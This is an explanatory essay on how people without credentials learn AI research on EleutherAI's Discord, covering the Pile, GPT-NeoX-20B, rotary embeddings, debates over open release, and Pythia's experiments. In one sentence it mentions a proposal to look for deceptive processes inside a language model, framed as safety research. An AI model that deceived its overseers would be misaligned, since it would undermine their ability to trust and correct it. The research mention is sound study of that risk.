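# Learning AI safety research without credentials in open Discord communities

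## Research taste and the public Discord lab

People usually learn machine learning research, including AI safety research, by taking a degree and then working for some years under a doctoral advisor or a senior colleague. Since 2020, some people with no research degree or supervisor have instead learned by joining projects on public servers on Discord, a chat service best known for its gaming communities. Each server hosts one community and is divided into channels, which are chat rooms for particular topics.

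The best documented case is EleutherAI. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to openly replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The group incorporated as a non-profit research institute in early 2023. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Much of its research concerns alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs).

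A newcomer to such a server may have no credential (a degree, post or affiliation that others accept as evidence of research ability), and nobody is assigned to supervise them. They learn by working on a shared project and taking correction from whoever is present, which is in effect a peer apprenticeship. How well this works depends a good deal on what a researcher has to learn.

### What is left after the programming

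Programming and mathematics are the easier skills to learn alone, since a program that fails usually does so at once. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Neel Nanda (2025) assumes those skills and writes about the decisions they leave open. Nanda, who works on interpretability and had supervised more than twenty papers by then, divides a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they run quick experiments to find out which questions are worth asking, and have to tell interesting anomalies from boring ones. In understanding, they have definite hypotheses and design experiments to distinguish between them. In distillation, they decide which claims the evidence supports and drop the rest.

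Newcomers have particular trouble with exploration, and learning more Python won't fix that. Exploration starts with an open question, such as "What changes in a language model when its developers train it for chat?", and nobody can name the right next experiment from that alone. A researcher has a hypothesis once the question is specific enough to say in advance what would count against it, as with "Does a chat model store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn?" Nanda has found that junior researchers often get stuck because they expect to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step while they are still exploring, and feel bad when they have neither.

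Research taste is the judgement a researcher uses to choose problems, design experiments and decide when to stop, before results show whether those choices were right. Nanda uses the phrase for all four stages of research, though people often use it only for choosing problems. He thinks talent matters, but that researchers mostly learn their taste.

New researchers develop research taste slowly. In the posts that follow that essay, Nanda explains why by comparing intuition to a neural network in training. A network starts with arbitrary settings and predicts badly, then improves as each error adjusts it, so what it learns depends on the number and quality of its examples. A new researcher's intuition starts out just as badly set, and examples are scarce. Researchers can notice a bug within minutes and may get a small experiment's result in hours or days, but they can wait months or even years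 to find out whether a project was worth choosing. Someone who runs one experiment every working day and changes projects every four months would see more than two hundred results in a year, but would find out at most three times whether they had chosen a good project. Those outcomes are also hard to interpret, because a project can fail through a bad idea, bad execution or bad luck. Someone who drops a project in its second month may never learn whether it would have worked.

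A mentor gives the student faster feedback, which works like labelled examples. The student proposes an experiment and hears the same afternoon that a duller explanation would produce the same plot. The student can also guess the mentor's answer before asking, and then study the cases where the guess was wrong. Without a mentor, the researcher learns mainly from outcomes. Nanda likens this to reinforcement learning, where a system may get its reward only after a long string of actions and has to work out which of them led to it.

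This is one supervisor's experience in one field, as Nanda says himself, and he doesn't measure how much faster people learn with a mentor. Interpretability is probably also a favourable case, because its experiments are often small and quick. Still, if he is roughly right, a server full of good programmers will correct a newcomer's code within the day, but early correction on what to work on will be scarce.

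### Apprenticeship without lessons

Anthropologists described how people learn a trade without lessons well before people tried to learn that way on chat servers. In 1991 Jean Lave, a social anthropologist, and Etienne Wenger, a former teacher with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, published *Situated Learning*, which introduced the term legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers do small, real tasks at the edge of a practice and take on a more central role as they become competent. Their participation is legitimate because the practitioners accept their presence, and peripheral because they have a limited share in the real work and can see the rest of it. In the extracts reprinted in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, the two insist that the concept is a way of understanding learning, not a teaching technique, and they distinguish learning from "intentional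 instruction".

Their cases included tailors, naval quartermasters and members of Alcoholics Anonymous, but the midwives of Yucatán make the idea clearest. *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice*, a chapter by Lave with roots in the same collaboration, takes the case from Brigitte Jordan's fieldwork. A girl in a midwife's family sits in the corner during a prenatal massage and hears stories of difficult births. Later she carries messages and fetches supplies. After she has had a child, she may come along to a birth and support the woman in labour, then give some massages herself. Over the years she takes on more of the work, starting with the tedious parts. She rarely asks questions, and her family may not think of any of this as teaching.

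The butchers' apprentices in the same chapter had an official training scheme but fared much worse. The supermarket manager put them on the meat-wrapping machine, where they were most useful. The machine was in a different room from where the journeymen cut the meat, so the apprentices could not see the skilled work, even though they had every right to be in the shop.

Lave argues that newcomers who can see the whole practice from the start know what to aim at, and that they learn from people slightly ahead of them as well as from masters, who often contribute mainly by admitting them to the practice. She disagrees with the sociologist Howard Becker, who had objected that apprenticeship leaves teaching scarce, so each apprentice must find someone willing to teach.

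For research, this answers Becker only partly. Lave's apprentices do without tests because the work itself shows how they are getting on. The same is true of code or a data-processing job, but not of choosing a research problem, for the reasons Nanda gives. A newcomer could watch experienced people choose problems for a long time before finding out which choices were good. A community with no entrance requirements can also be hard to get into, and Mark Tennant, a critic quoted in the overview *Jean Lave, Etienne Wenger and communities of practice*, complained that Lave and Wenger were so eager to debunk formal education and accreditation that they neglected power and access.

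### How EleutherAI runs a project

*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), written by members of the group, describes how its Discord server works. Anyone can join the server. The group has no formal membership, and people are members if they consider themselves members. Some channels hold general discussion, from casual talk to technical argument, and others coordinate particular projects. All are open to everyone on the server except a few private channels for administration and moderation. The general channels are few and can get chaotic, but Phang and colleagues think this has a good side, because people overhear what others are working on.

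This was unusual even among open research groups. BigScience, a large collaboration that built open language models, worked in an invitation-only Slack workspace. LAION, which assembles open image datasets, had a public Discord server but relied heavily on private threads and did a substantial part of its research on a second server hidden from outsiders.

Nearly all of EleutherAI's discussion happens in writing, with only a few regular voice sessions, so a newcomer can search a project's messages from months earlier and follow along from any time zone. This could help newcomers develop research taste, because published papers mostly show the experiments that worked, while people in the channels also post half-supported conjectures and negative results. Phang and colleagues attribute this openness partly to the lighthearted tone that Discord encourages. Someone reading back through a project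 channel can stop at a decision the team faced, guess what will happen, and scroll on to find out. Doing so provides some of the data Nanda says new researchers lack, although Phang and colleagues do not report how many newcomers read the channels this way.

A project usually begins when a new paper or announcement interests someone, or when an existing project raises a question. That person often runs the first experiments alone, then recruits volunteers from the server if enough others are interested. Once the project has a fairly clear scope, the group can ask EleutherAI for computing resources, such as time on the graphics processors that train large models. The project may also get its own channel, where members outside the project read updates and some help with a bug or offer expertise. When the work is finished, the group announces it to the whole server.

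Nobody assigns a mentor at any point in this sequence. The person who starts a project has already picked the problem, and first finds out what others think of the choice when people do or don't volunteer. That feedback comes much sooner than the months Nanda describes. But it measures interest, and people excited by the same new paper may not be the best judges of whether a follow-up is worth doing. A newcomer who joins an existing project doesn't have to choose a problem. They clean data or track down a bug, the sort of small, real task Lave and Wenger had in mind, and get feedback on it quickly. The model also has drawbacks for the projects themselves, including volunteers who drift away.

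### "Not really a place for beginners"

Phang and colleagues report having seen people with minimal computer science backgrounds and no prior research knowledge become core contributors, or lead projects, "within a matter of weeks". They present this as anecdote, and it should be treated as one, because they don't name these people or say how many there were, or how many other newcomers tried and got nowhere. They were also recommending their own group's model to other labs.

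EleutherAI's *FAQ* would give a beginner rather different expectations. The group tells people who are new to machine learning and want to build skills that EleutherAI is "not really a place for beginners" to learn the subject. It encourages them to browse and lurk (read without taking part), and points them to friendlier servers such as those of fast.ai and LearnAITogether. It generally advises newcomers to explore, get a feel for who is working on what, and then introduce themselves or write to the lead of a project that appeals to them. By November 2026, EleutherAI was blunter on its website, where it asked people interested in learning about AI research to "primarily observe".

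Both accounts can be true. A few very fast starters could account for the anecdote, while the FAQ is written for everyone who turns up. The group had also changed from volunteers with day jobs into an institute with paid staff.

An open server lets people in, but its members haven't agreed to teach them. When EleutherAI announced its institute in 2023, it promised to keep the server open and repeated a comparison that Stella Biderman, one of its leaders, often makes to a research institute with open doors, where anyone can wander in, listen to the meetings and even chime in. Some teaching did go on. EleutherAI's second retrospective describes reading groups and a modified version of Richard Ngo's alignment curriculum that the group ran for newer members. More recently, EleutherAI acknowledged in *Building the Global Research Community* that public models, data and code "are not enough" and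 that researchers also need compute, mentorship and a chance to lead their own work. It provides mentors through a separate summer programme, SOAR.

Lurking gives a newcomer only part of what the midwife's daughter gets. She begins by listening in the corner, but she is soon running errands. Lave and Wenger write, in a passage that *Jean Lave, Etienne Wenger and communities of practice* also quotes, that newcomers learn to talk as practitioners do so that they can take part, and that listening is no substitute for taking part. Someone who only reads the channels can see how the group works, but nobody corrects their mistakes because they don't post.

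Having no degree, having no supervisor and having no prior skill are different things, though accounts of the server also tend to conflate them. The reflections that EleutherAI (2021) published after its first year, in which contributors gave their occupations, show the difference. Jason Phang was a doctoral student at New York University, and so presumably had an advisor there, if not on the server. Eric Hallahan was an undergraduate who started as a lurker and within about five months was helping with the early development of GPT-NeoX, the group's software for training large models, as well as writing papers and maintaining a website. Laurence Golding, a web developer, found the server through a Reddit post and spent the next month scraping and processing data. Janko Prester, a front-end engineer, got in because machine-learning engineers needed JavaScript but despised it. Neither Golding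 nor Prester mentions having or lacking a degree, but both could already program.

Horace He, another contributor, wrote there that EleutherAI was full of people without "traditional credentials". The phrase refers to degrees and positions, not ability. Phang and colleagues describe the early members as mostly software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields, so many of them arrived with years of practice in skills the projects could use.

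The three gaps also close in different ways. A missing degree doesn't matter on a server that doesn't require one, though it may when the person applies for a job. Someone who cannot yet program will mostly have to learn elsewhere, according to the FAQ. Other members would have to fill in for a missing supervisor, whose absence matters most for taste. A web developer can write a working scraper in the first week without knowing whether the dataset is worth building, and depends on whoever is in the channel for an opinion.

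## Building language models with volunteers, 2020 to 2022

EleutherAI started as a joke on a Discord server run by Shawn Presser. In the summer of 2020, Connor Leahy saw a paper that almost made it look feasible to train even larger language models, and he posted about it there. Another member answered "this but unironically". A handful of people made plans in Presser's channels for a while, then set up their own server. In its first-year retrospective, EleutherAI said the founders didn't expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had nothing better to do.

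The group had computing power because Leahy, who had tried to reproduce GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, the year before, still had access to many of Google's machine-learning chips, called TPUs, through a Google research programme. To use the chips, the group had to use Google's programming library, TensorFlow, and Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure extension for very large models. Sid Black complained in the chat about two functions that had nearly the same name but did different things. Much of the early work on GPT-Neo, the group's first model, involved problems like this, and a patient programmer could help solve them without having read much of the research literature.

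### Collecting the Pile

OpenAI had not released the text it trained GPT-3 on, so the volunteers collected their own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. The twelve authors divided the sources among themselves. For instance, Travis Hoppe processed court opinions and philosophy papers, and Anish Thite processed Hacker News comment threads. Each source was a separate job with a clear end, which made the work easy to hand to someone new.

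Laurence Golding, the web developer who had joined from Reddit, processed a collection called OpenWebText2 and wrote the code that removed duplicates. To build the collection, the team gathered every link posted to Reddit up to April 2020, added up each link's votes, and dropped any with a score below three. They then downloaded the pages and removed near-copies. This left about 17 million of the 69 million documents in the unfiltered version.

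Golding and his colleagues had to use their judgement to choose the threshold, but they could draw on OpenAI's earlier use of Reddit votes as a rough sign of quality for GPT-2's training data. Golding later wrote that he had learned how much grind lies behind a nice paper, and that machine-learning methods often don't generalise well to different datasets. The second lesson is closer to research taste, and he seems to have learned it by doing the tedious work.

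The team also recorded what it left out and why. The volunteers scraped and processed Literotica, a site for amateur erotic fiction, but then decided not to use it. They had dropped fan fiction because other sources were easier to obtain, so Literotica would have been the only short fiction in the dataset and might have skewed a model trained on it. The site also contained a lot of racial stereotyping and would have needed more checking than they had given any other source.

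Gao and colleagues then tested whether the variety helped. They trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), one on the Pile, one on a filtered web crawl called CC-100 and one on raw web pages, using about 40 GB of text for each. On WikiText, a standard test of how well a model predicts encyclopedia articles, the Pile model had a perplexity (lower is better) of 5.59, against 8.27 for the CC-100 model and 11.75 for the raw-page model. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the Pile and CC-100 models scored about the same, at 50.1% and 49.7%.

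The Pile paper reports that five of the 22 datasets broke the terms of service of the sites they came from and included work by writers who had no chance to consent. The Pile also contained Books3, a large set of books copied from a private file-sharing site. Stella Biderman, a mathematician, wrote the paper's analysis of copyright law, which relies on the American doctrine of fair use and includes a footnote saying that it isn't legal advice. A university might have sent a project like this to a lawyer or an ethics board.

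### From GPT-Neo to GPT-NeoX-20B

The group trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Members saw them as practice for building something the size of GPT-3 and largely forgot about them for months. They released the models in March 2021 and were surprised by the response. Meanwhile, the cloud company CoreWeave had agreed to supply graphics processors (GPUs) for a much larger model in return for thanks, a compressed version that would be easier to run, and a promise to publish the weights, the trained values of the parameters. A worldwide chip shortage delayed that project, so Ben Wang and others used the idle TPUs to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that they released in June 2021. It performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size.

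The CoreWeave machines were ready in late 2021. Volunteers spent two weeks getting the network between them to work, then started training GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, on 96 GPUs. The group released the model on 9 February 2022 and described it in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022). They believed it was the largest dense language model (one that uses all its parameters on every word) with public weights. By the end of 2022 it was tied for sixth largest, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

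The team had planned to train the model on one pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers at the time usually showed a model each document only once, for fear that it would start memorising. But at the end of the pass the model was still getting better at predicting text it hadn't seen, so the team sensibly carried on into a second pass, stopping in late January. A few months later DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" results, which implied that most large models had been trained on too little text for their size. EleutherAI says in its second retrospective that its own model had ended up at the recommended ratio of text to model size "completely by happenstance".

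Black and colleagues list who did what, so some of the first-year testimonies can be checked against the work. Eric Hallahan, the undergraduate who began as a lurker, is one of three lead authors. Within about a year of arriving, he had worked on the training infrastructure, the position encoding and the carbon emissions estimate. Golding helped with evaluations and position encoding experiments. Janko Prester, whose JavaScript skills got him in, describes his EleutherAI projects as some of the coolest he ever worked on. He is not listed as an author on this paper or *The Pile*, so author lists can evidently leave out people who built things around the research.

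Shivanshu Purohit worked on evaluations for the 20B paper and is one of its authors. He heard of the group in August 2020 during a paper discussion on another Discord server, when he was annoyed at not having access to GPT-3. He watched for a while before joining in. A year later he wrote that he had found his first stable job in large part through friends he made at EleutherAI, and that he had started to focus on AI safety for the first time because the people around him talked about it. EleutherAI chose which members to quote in an anniversary post, so their experiences were probably among the better ones.

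### Mistakes made in public

The team training the 20B model wanted to keep every checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training, so that researchers could later study how the model had developed. Through an oversight, the team had set up too little storage to hold them all, and members noticed after training had begun. They thought it safest to leave the run alone and move old checkpoints to other storage by hand. More than once, somebody forgot to do this, the disk filled, the run crashed, and the team had to repair the damage.

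They found another mistake too late to fix it. Each layer of the network has an attention part, which lets each word draw on earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers going into each part. The design called for both parts to share one normalisation, but the code applied a separate one to each. Small-scale tests suggested that this made no difference to performance. Black and colleagues still reported the mistake, which anyone later studying how the model worked would have needed to know about.

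The most embarrassing error was in the evaluation of GPT-NeoX-20B. The model was too large for one GPU, so the training software split its weights into pieces, and the team wrote code to merge them into ordinary files. A bug in that code made the merged model slightly worse. EleutherAI had already announced, based on the merged version, that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse than a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's FairSeq project on standard tests such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The paper used the unmerged weights and reported better results. A year later, people were still asking the group why its model had been disappointing.

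The retrospective's statement that the original claim "wasn't in fact true" is only partly right. In the corrected results, GPT-NeoX-20B scores higher than the FairSeq model on LAMBADA (72.0% to 70.9%) but lower on HellaSwag (53.5% to 55.4%). The current table in EleutherAI's *Announcing 20B* puts the models in the same order as the corrected results on both tests. Across all 32 evaluations in the paper, the EleutherAI model scored higher on 22, lower on four and within the margin of error on six.

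Black and colleagues first thought their models did worse than FairSeq's on HellaSwag because the Pile contains so much that isn't prose, such as computer code. Then they noticed that their models beat FairSeq's by roughly the same amount on LAMBADA, a very similar task, which this explanation couldn't account for. They dropped it and called the gap "largely inexplicable". A newcomer reading along would have seen researchers test a convenient explanation against a second result and give it up.

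Merging errors are harder to learn from than a full disk. A crash is obvious, but a damaged model still produces sentences and a believable score, so somebody has to suspect that the score is too low. *GPT-NeoX 20B Pretraining*, the run's public log on the experiment-recording service Weights & Biases, now carries a warning that the scores logged during training understate the model's true performance. Making the log public didn't do much by itself to get errors corrected. The team left it unannounced to see who would notice, and the first person they know of who did was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whom everyone else ignored.

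EleutherAI also found that a model's score on an exam could depend heavily on the scoring method, even when the model and the testing code both worked correctly. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to anatomy. The recommended method shows the model a question with four lettered answers and checks which letter it assigns the highest probability. The group tried comparing the probabilities of the answers themselves. On one anatomy question, the model then had to assign a higher probability to "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" than to the other three phrases, instead of assigning the highest probability to "C". Average accuracy rose by about as much as the group would have expected from increasing the model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

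A model can know an answer and still be bad at matching it to a letter. Someone who compared two published scores without checking the method could mistake a difference in the exam for a difference in ability. Anyone testing a model for dangerous skills faces the same problem. Black and colleagues give a related warning. The MMLU paper had concluded that showing a model a few worked examples first didn't help on its test, but it had tried only GPT-3. EleutherAI's and FairSeq's models improved a good deal with five examples.

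### Rotary embeddings and collective taste

The best documented case of the group backing an idea early concerns word order. All these models are transformers, in which each token draws on other tokens. How much it draws on each one depends on the dot product of two lists of numbers, a query and a key, which the model computes by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This calculation alone ignores where the tokens are, so GPT-3 learned a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, and Google's T5 learned adjustments for the distance between two tokens.

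In early 2021 Jianlin Su proposed a different method on a Chinese-language blog. His rotary position embeddings treat the entries of the query and key as pairs, and turn each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. If the token is at position m, the pair (x₁, x₂) becomes

(x₁ cos mθ − x₂ sin mθ, x₁ sin mθ + x₂ cos mθ)

where θ is a fixed angle. Suppose θ is 30 degrees and both the query and the key start as (1, 0). A query at position 5 turns through 150 degrees and a key at position 3 through 90. They end up 60 degrees apart, and their dot product is cos 60°, or 0.5. Ten positions further on, at 15 and 13, both have turned another 300 degrees, so they are still 60 degrees apart and the result is still 0.5. If the key is at position 2 instead, with the query at 5, they are 90 degrees apart and the dot product is zero.

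In general, two vectors q and k at positions m and n have the dot product |q||k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ), where φ is the angle from k to q before any rotation. The positions affect it only through the distance m − n, so the model gets relative position without learning it. A real query has many pairs of entries, and each pair turns at its own rate. In GPT-NeoX-20B, θ for pair i is 10000^(−2i/d), where i starts from zero and d is the number of entries rotated. The first pair turns by about 57 degrees per token, and the last barely turns. The team rotated only a quarter of the entries because its early experiments suggested this gave the best balance of quality and speed.

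Many members first asked how this differed from the sinusoidal encoding in the original transformer, which also uses sines and cosines. The older method adds them to each entry separately, while Su's multiplies by them and mixes two entries together. According to their project log on Weights & Biases, members first compared it with learned positions on 13 April 2021 and added T5's method to the comparison two days later. A week after the first test, they published the results in a post signed by eight people, including Hallahan.

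EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* (2021) reports two main comparisons, each scored by loss on text the model hadn't seen, where lower is better.

| Test | Learned positions | T5's method | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 125 million parameters, OpenWebText2 | 2.809 | 2.801 | 2.759 |
| About 1.4 billion parameters, the Pile | 2.240 | 2.223 | 2.173 |

The larger rotary model also learned about 30% faster than the one with learned positions, and 10 to 20% faster than the one with T5's method. The extra computation slowed training by only 1 to 3%. The runs were short, and the post gives one figure for each method, with no measure of how much repeated runs would vary. But rotary performed best at both sizes and in two separate codebases, and the authors were right to be impressed, because most proposed improvements to the transformer hadn't carried over from one codebase to another.

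Other developers have since adopted rotary positional encoding, including the makers of the Qwen and DeepSeek models. EleutherAI wrote about two years later that models such as GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA had made the method popular, though they needed further tricks to handle texts longer than those they had trained on. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, calls it one of the most popular encodings in language models, but disputes the common belief that it works by weakening the link between distant tokens. Inside Google's Gemma 7B, the fast-turning pairs seem to support attention to particular positions, and the slow ones probably carry meaning.

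Su invented the method, and EleutherAI credited him. The group contributed by noticing an idea still known mainly in Chinese research circles and running a fair test of it within days. I'd be careful about reading too much into one success, since the same log records a March experiment with another change to attention that never made it into the 20B model. This was also an unusually easy test of research taste, because the group could try the idea on a small model and get a result in days.

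### The argument over release

Members said safety was a main reason for building these models. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that outsiders can't do some of the most important safety research without a large model of their own. Interpretability researchers need the weights, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-3, and some abilities worth studying appear only in larger models. The group thought models of this size were safe enough to release because GPT-3 already existed and nothing terrible had happened. It said it would not release a quadrillion-parameter model, since nobody could know what such a system might do.

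The post also claims that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, which showed every well-funded organisation that making models bigger would work. If volunteers with donated computers could build large models this way, so could a government or a large company. Black and colleagues add that the organisations pushing hardest for stronger AI already had better models than GPT-NeoX-20B, so the release would mostly help people with less money. They say this argument depends on the circumstances of each release.

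The argument against openness is that public models, data and training code make it cheaper for everyone to build stronger systems, which leaves less time to work out how to control them. Leahy had heard a version of this argument in 2019, when people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, persuaded him not to release his copy of GPT-2 because doing so would set a bad precedent. After leaving EleutherAI in 2022, he co-founded Conjecture, a company that does not publish its models by default. Nora Belrose, who joined EleutherAI later to work on interpretability, thought too many people in alignment saw openness as harmful, and strongly disagreed with them.

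Gao and colleagues accepted that the Pile might speed up AI development, but replied that halting technology is close to impossible and that researchers can solve alignment only by building systems and seeing how they fail. The first reply is weak because someone who can't stop a development can still choose not to speed it up. The second is better, but it supports releasing a model only if people then use it for safety research. In the online discussion *How harmful are improvements in AI*, a critic who faulted the group for speeding up AI agreed that the open model would contribute to safety research. The two sides disagreed about whether that contribution was worth the acceleration.

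The evidence that public releases helped research is mixed. Black and colleagues cite several papers on the limits and ethics of language models that depended on earlier public releases. They had also hoped that researchers would use the 20B model's checkpoints to study how models change during training, but EleutherAI later reported that it had received no serious requests for them. Other organisations had released larger models by the end of 2022, one of them as big as GPT-3. This suggests that EleutherAI did not make such models public much sooner than others would have, which makes both the harm and the benefit of its releases look smaller, though nobody has measured either.

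Working in the open also made it harder to be cautious. The group could think carefully before releasing a model, but, as Phang and colleagues concede, it couldn't review everything said in its channels as carefully and relied on members to be responsible.

### What carried over to safety research

Volunteers practised several skills that were directly useful for safety work. An interpretability researcher has to know how a model handles position and normalisation before making claims about what its parts do. Someone who has traced a bad score to a merging bug will be slower to believe a surprising result. The evaluation software that the group built to compare its models with others became a common tool for testing language models. Purohit later helped build Pythia, a set of models designed for studying how training changes them.

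Few of the newcomers had to choose a safety problem. Leahy wrote the discussion of alignment in *The Pile*. In the 20B paper, Leahy, Leo Gao, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell wrote the alignment section, while Hallahan, Golding and Purohit are listed under engineering, experiments and environmental impact. They may well have argued about alignment in the channels, and Purohit was clearly interested in it. But someone could do excellent work on either project without having to say which danger an experiment was meant to reduce, or what result would show that it had failed.

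The alignment section proposes five lines of research that GPT-NeoX-20B might support, including looking for deceptive processes inside it and using a language model to judge whether another system's behaviour matches human values. These were suggestions for other people to pursue, and the team could finish and release the model without testing them.

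## Joining the Pythia and tuned lens projects

By late 2022 researchers no longer depended on EleutherAI for access to large models, and the group turned to studying how such models learn. Stella Biderman had wanted for almost a year to train Pythia, a family of models for this purpose. She opened a channel for the project, partly to get people working together in public again after the server had gone quiet earlier that year. A second line of work soon began alongside it, including the tuned lens, a tool for reading a model's intermediate predictions. According to EleutherAI, nearly a dozen people were before long writing papers on the two lines of work.

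### Why save 154 copies of a model?

Suppose a finished language model associates nurses with women. A researcher can measure this bias, but can't tell from the finished model when it appeared. With checkpoints saved throughout training, they can narrow down when it did. If they also know the order of the training data, they can look up the text the model trained on during that period. And if models of several sizes trained on the same text in the same order, the researcher can test whether size affects the bias without differences in the data confusing the result.

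Researchers couldn't do all of this with earlier public models. Meta had not released the training data for its OPT models. EleutherAI had trained its earlier models with different code and on data in different orders, although researchers often treated them as a family.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, and models that shared a dataset received the same text in the same order. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, one after each of steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and one after every thousandth step up to 143,000. They also published a script that reproduces the exact training data used at each step.

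EleutherAI had shared the 20B model's checkpoints only on request, but it put Pythia's online for anyone to download. Within a week of the release on 16 December 2022, two papers had cited the models and a dozen people had written to EleutherAI about them.

The team then trained the whole suite again. In the first version, three models had used larger batches of text than the others, and the suite's two largest models had followed a slightly different schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model. Biderman and her colleagues didn't expect these differences to affect their findings, but the suite was meant for controlled comparisons, so its models should have been trained the same way. They replaced the models on 31 March 2023 and reran every analysis. Altogether the training took 544,280 GPU-hours, or about 62 years on a single GPU. Stability AI provided the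 computers.

The Pythia team did not train several copies of each model from different random starting points. Doing that properly, with 25 copies, would have cost about $10 million. So a researcher who finds something odd in one Pythia model can check whether it appears in other sizes, but not whether it appears in a copy of the same model trained from a different starting point.

In one of the first experiments, the team tested whether a model memorises text from late in training more often. Several of them expected it would, because they thought of a transformer as gradually working new information into what it already had, and it would have had less time to absorb later text. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages turned up at about the same rate throughout training, which contradicted the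 hypothesis but still led to some practical advice. Developers can't keep a model from memorising a particular text by moving it to the start or end of training, but they can put it early so that they have time to notice if the model memorises it.

In another experiment, the team tested how much a model's arithmetic depends on how often the numbers appeared in its training data. They gave models multiplication problems with four worked examples and compared accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers and the rarest tenth. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the gap was 13 percentage points at step 13,000 and 76 at the end of training. For the 160-million-parameter model, it never rose above about 11. Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" in the larger models after step 65,000, but the multiplication gap had already reached 47 points by then, so the change looks more gradual.

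### Changing the pronouns

For the experiment on gender bias, the team resumed training from a checkpoint near the end of training, using the same text as before but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of training, with models of 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. With the 1.4-billion model, they also tried changing the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%. Because the text was otherwise identical, any change in the result should come from the pronouns.

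The team used two tests, WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. WinoBias has sentences about people in stereotyped jobs. In one, a mover greets a librarian and asks where to find the books. The team asked the model whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian", and counted how often it chose the stereotyped answer. A score of 1 means it always did, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs has pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

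Biderman and colleagues give the scores only as graphs. On WinoBias, the retrained models chose the stereotyped answer less often at every size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. On CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell at every size, most of all in the larger models, which had more of it to begin with. The retrained models did about as well as the originals on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, so the change had done little damage to their general ability.

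The experiment shows fairly convincingly that text from the last 7% of training can shift these scores. Whether it made the models less biased is harder to say. The team skewed the pronouns towards feminine ones instead of balancing them, and a model that favours the opposite stereotype is still biased. If "her" is the stereotyped answer about half the time on WinoBias, a model could also move towards 0.5 just by learning to answer "her" more often, while still associating librarians with women. This wouldn't explain why the largest model went past neutral. Neither test was built for this kind of model, so the team adapted both. CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and the team leaves open whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

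### Mohammad Aflah Khan and the GitHub issue

Mohammad Aflah Khan, an undergraduate in computer science at IIIT Delhi, was working on another research project when he saw a tweet announcing the Pythia models. He told EleutherAI in an interview that the models were a "lifesaver" for that project, though the project never reached a firm conclusion. While looking through Pythia's code on GitHub, he found a public request for help testing the models for bias. He answered it, and that was his first contribution. He also liked the Discord server, where people whose papers he had admired were "just hanging out".

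According to the paper's contribution notes, Khan helped write the CrowS-Pairs test and analysed its results. Hailey Schoelkopf planned the bias experiment, and Herbie Bradley, of the University of Cambridge, ran WinoBias. Oskar van der Wal, of the University of Amsterdam, also helped with CrowS-Pairs, and had already published work on how language models acquire gender bias and why it is hard to measure. Khan therefore had only part of one experiment to do, and a specialist in the subject worked on the same part.

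The paper came out in April 2023, at most about four months after Khan answered a stranger's request, and he was one of its 13 authors. He later said the bias work was the contribution he was proudest of. EleutherAI's staff page now lists him as a member of technical staff.

However, Khan already had research experience, so his case doesn't show that the server can teach someone research from nothing. In his second semester he had joined a university lab, the Laboratory for Computational Social Systems, where he worked on hate speech and bias, which is close to what the issue asked for. He had also contributed to KerasNLP, a language-processing library, through Google's summer programme for open-source developers. He had no degree yet and no connection to EleutherAI, but it still let him join an important project based on work anyone could inspect.

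### Hailey Schoelkopf's route through BigScience

Schoelkopf, the paper's joint first author, trained the Pythia models while she was an undergraduate at Yale. She too had done research before, at BigScience, whose workspace was invitation-only. According to her résumé (Schoelkopf, 2024), she worked there as an independent researcher from March to November 2022. She studied how to train models to follow instructions in many languages. She also compared efficient ways of adapting an existing model to a new language, which meant rebuilding many published methods and reproducing their results.

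Biderman had become heavily involved in BigScience that year and met Schoelkopf there. She also met Lintang Sutawika, who later ran Pythia's experiment on common and rare numbers. Schoelkopf joined EleutherAI in September, and the group released the first version of the Pythia suite three months later. By the second round of training, she was using up to 256 GPUs at once for the largest models.

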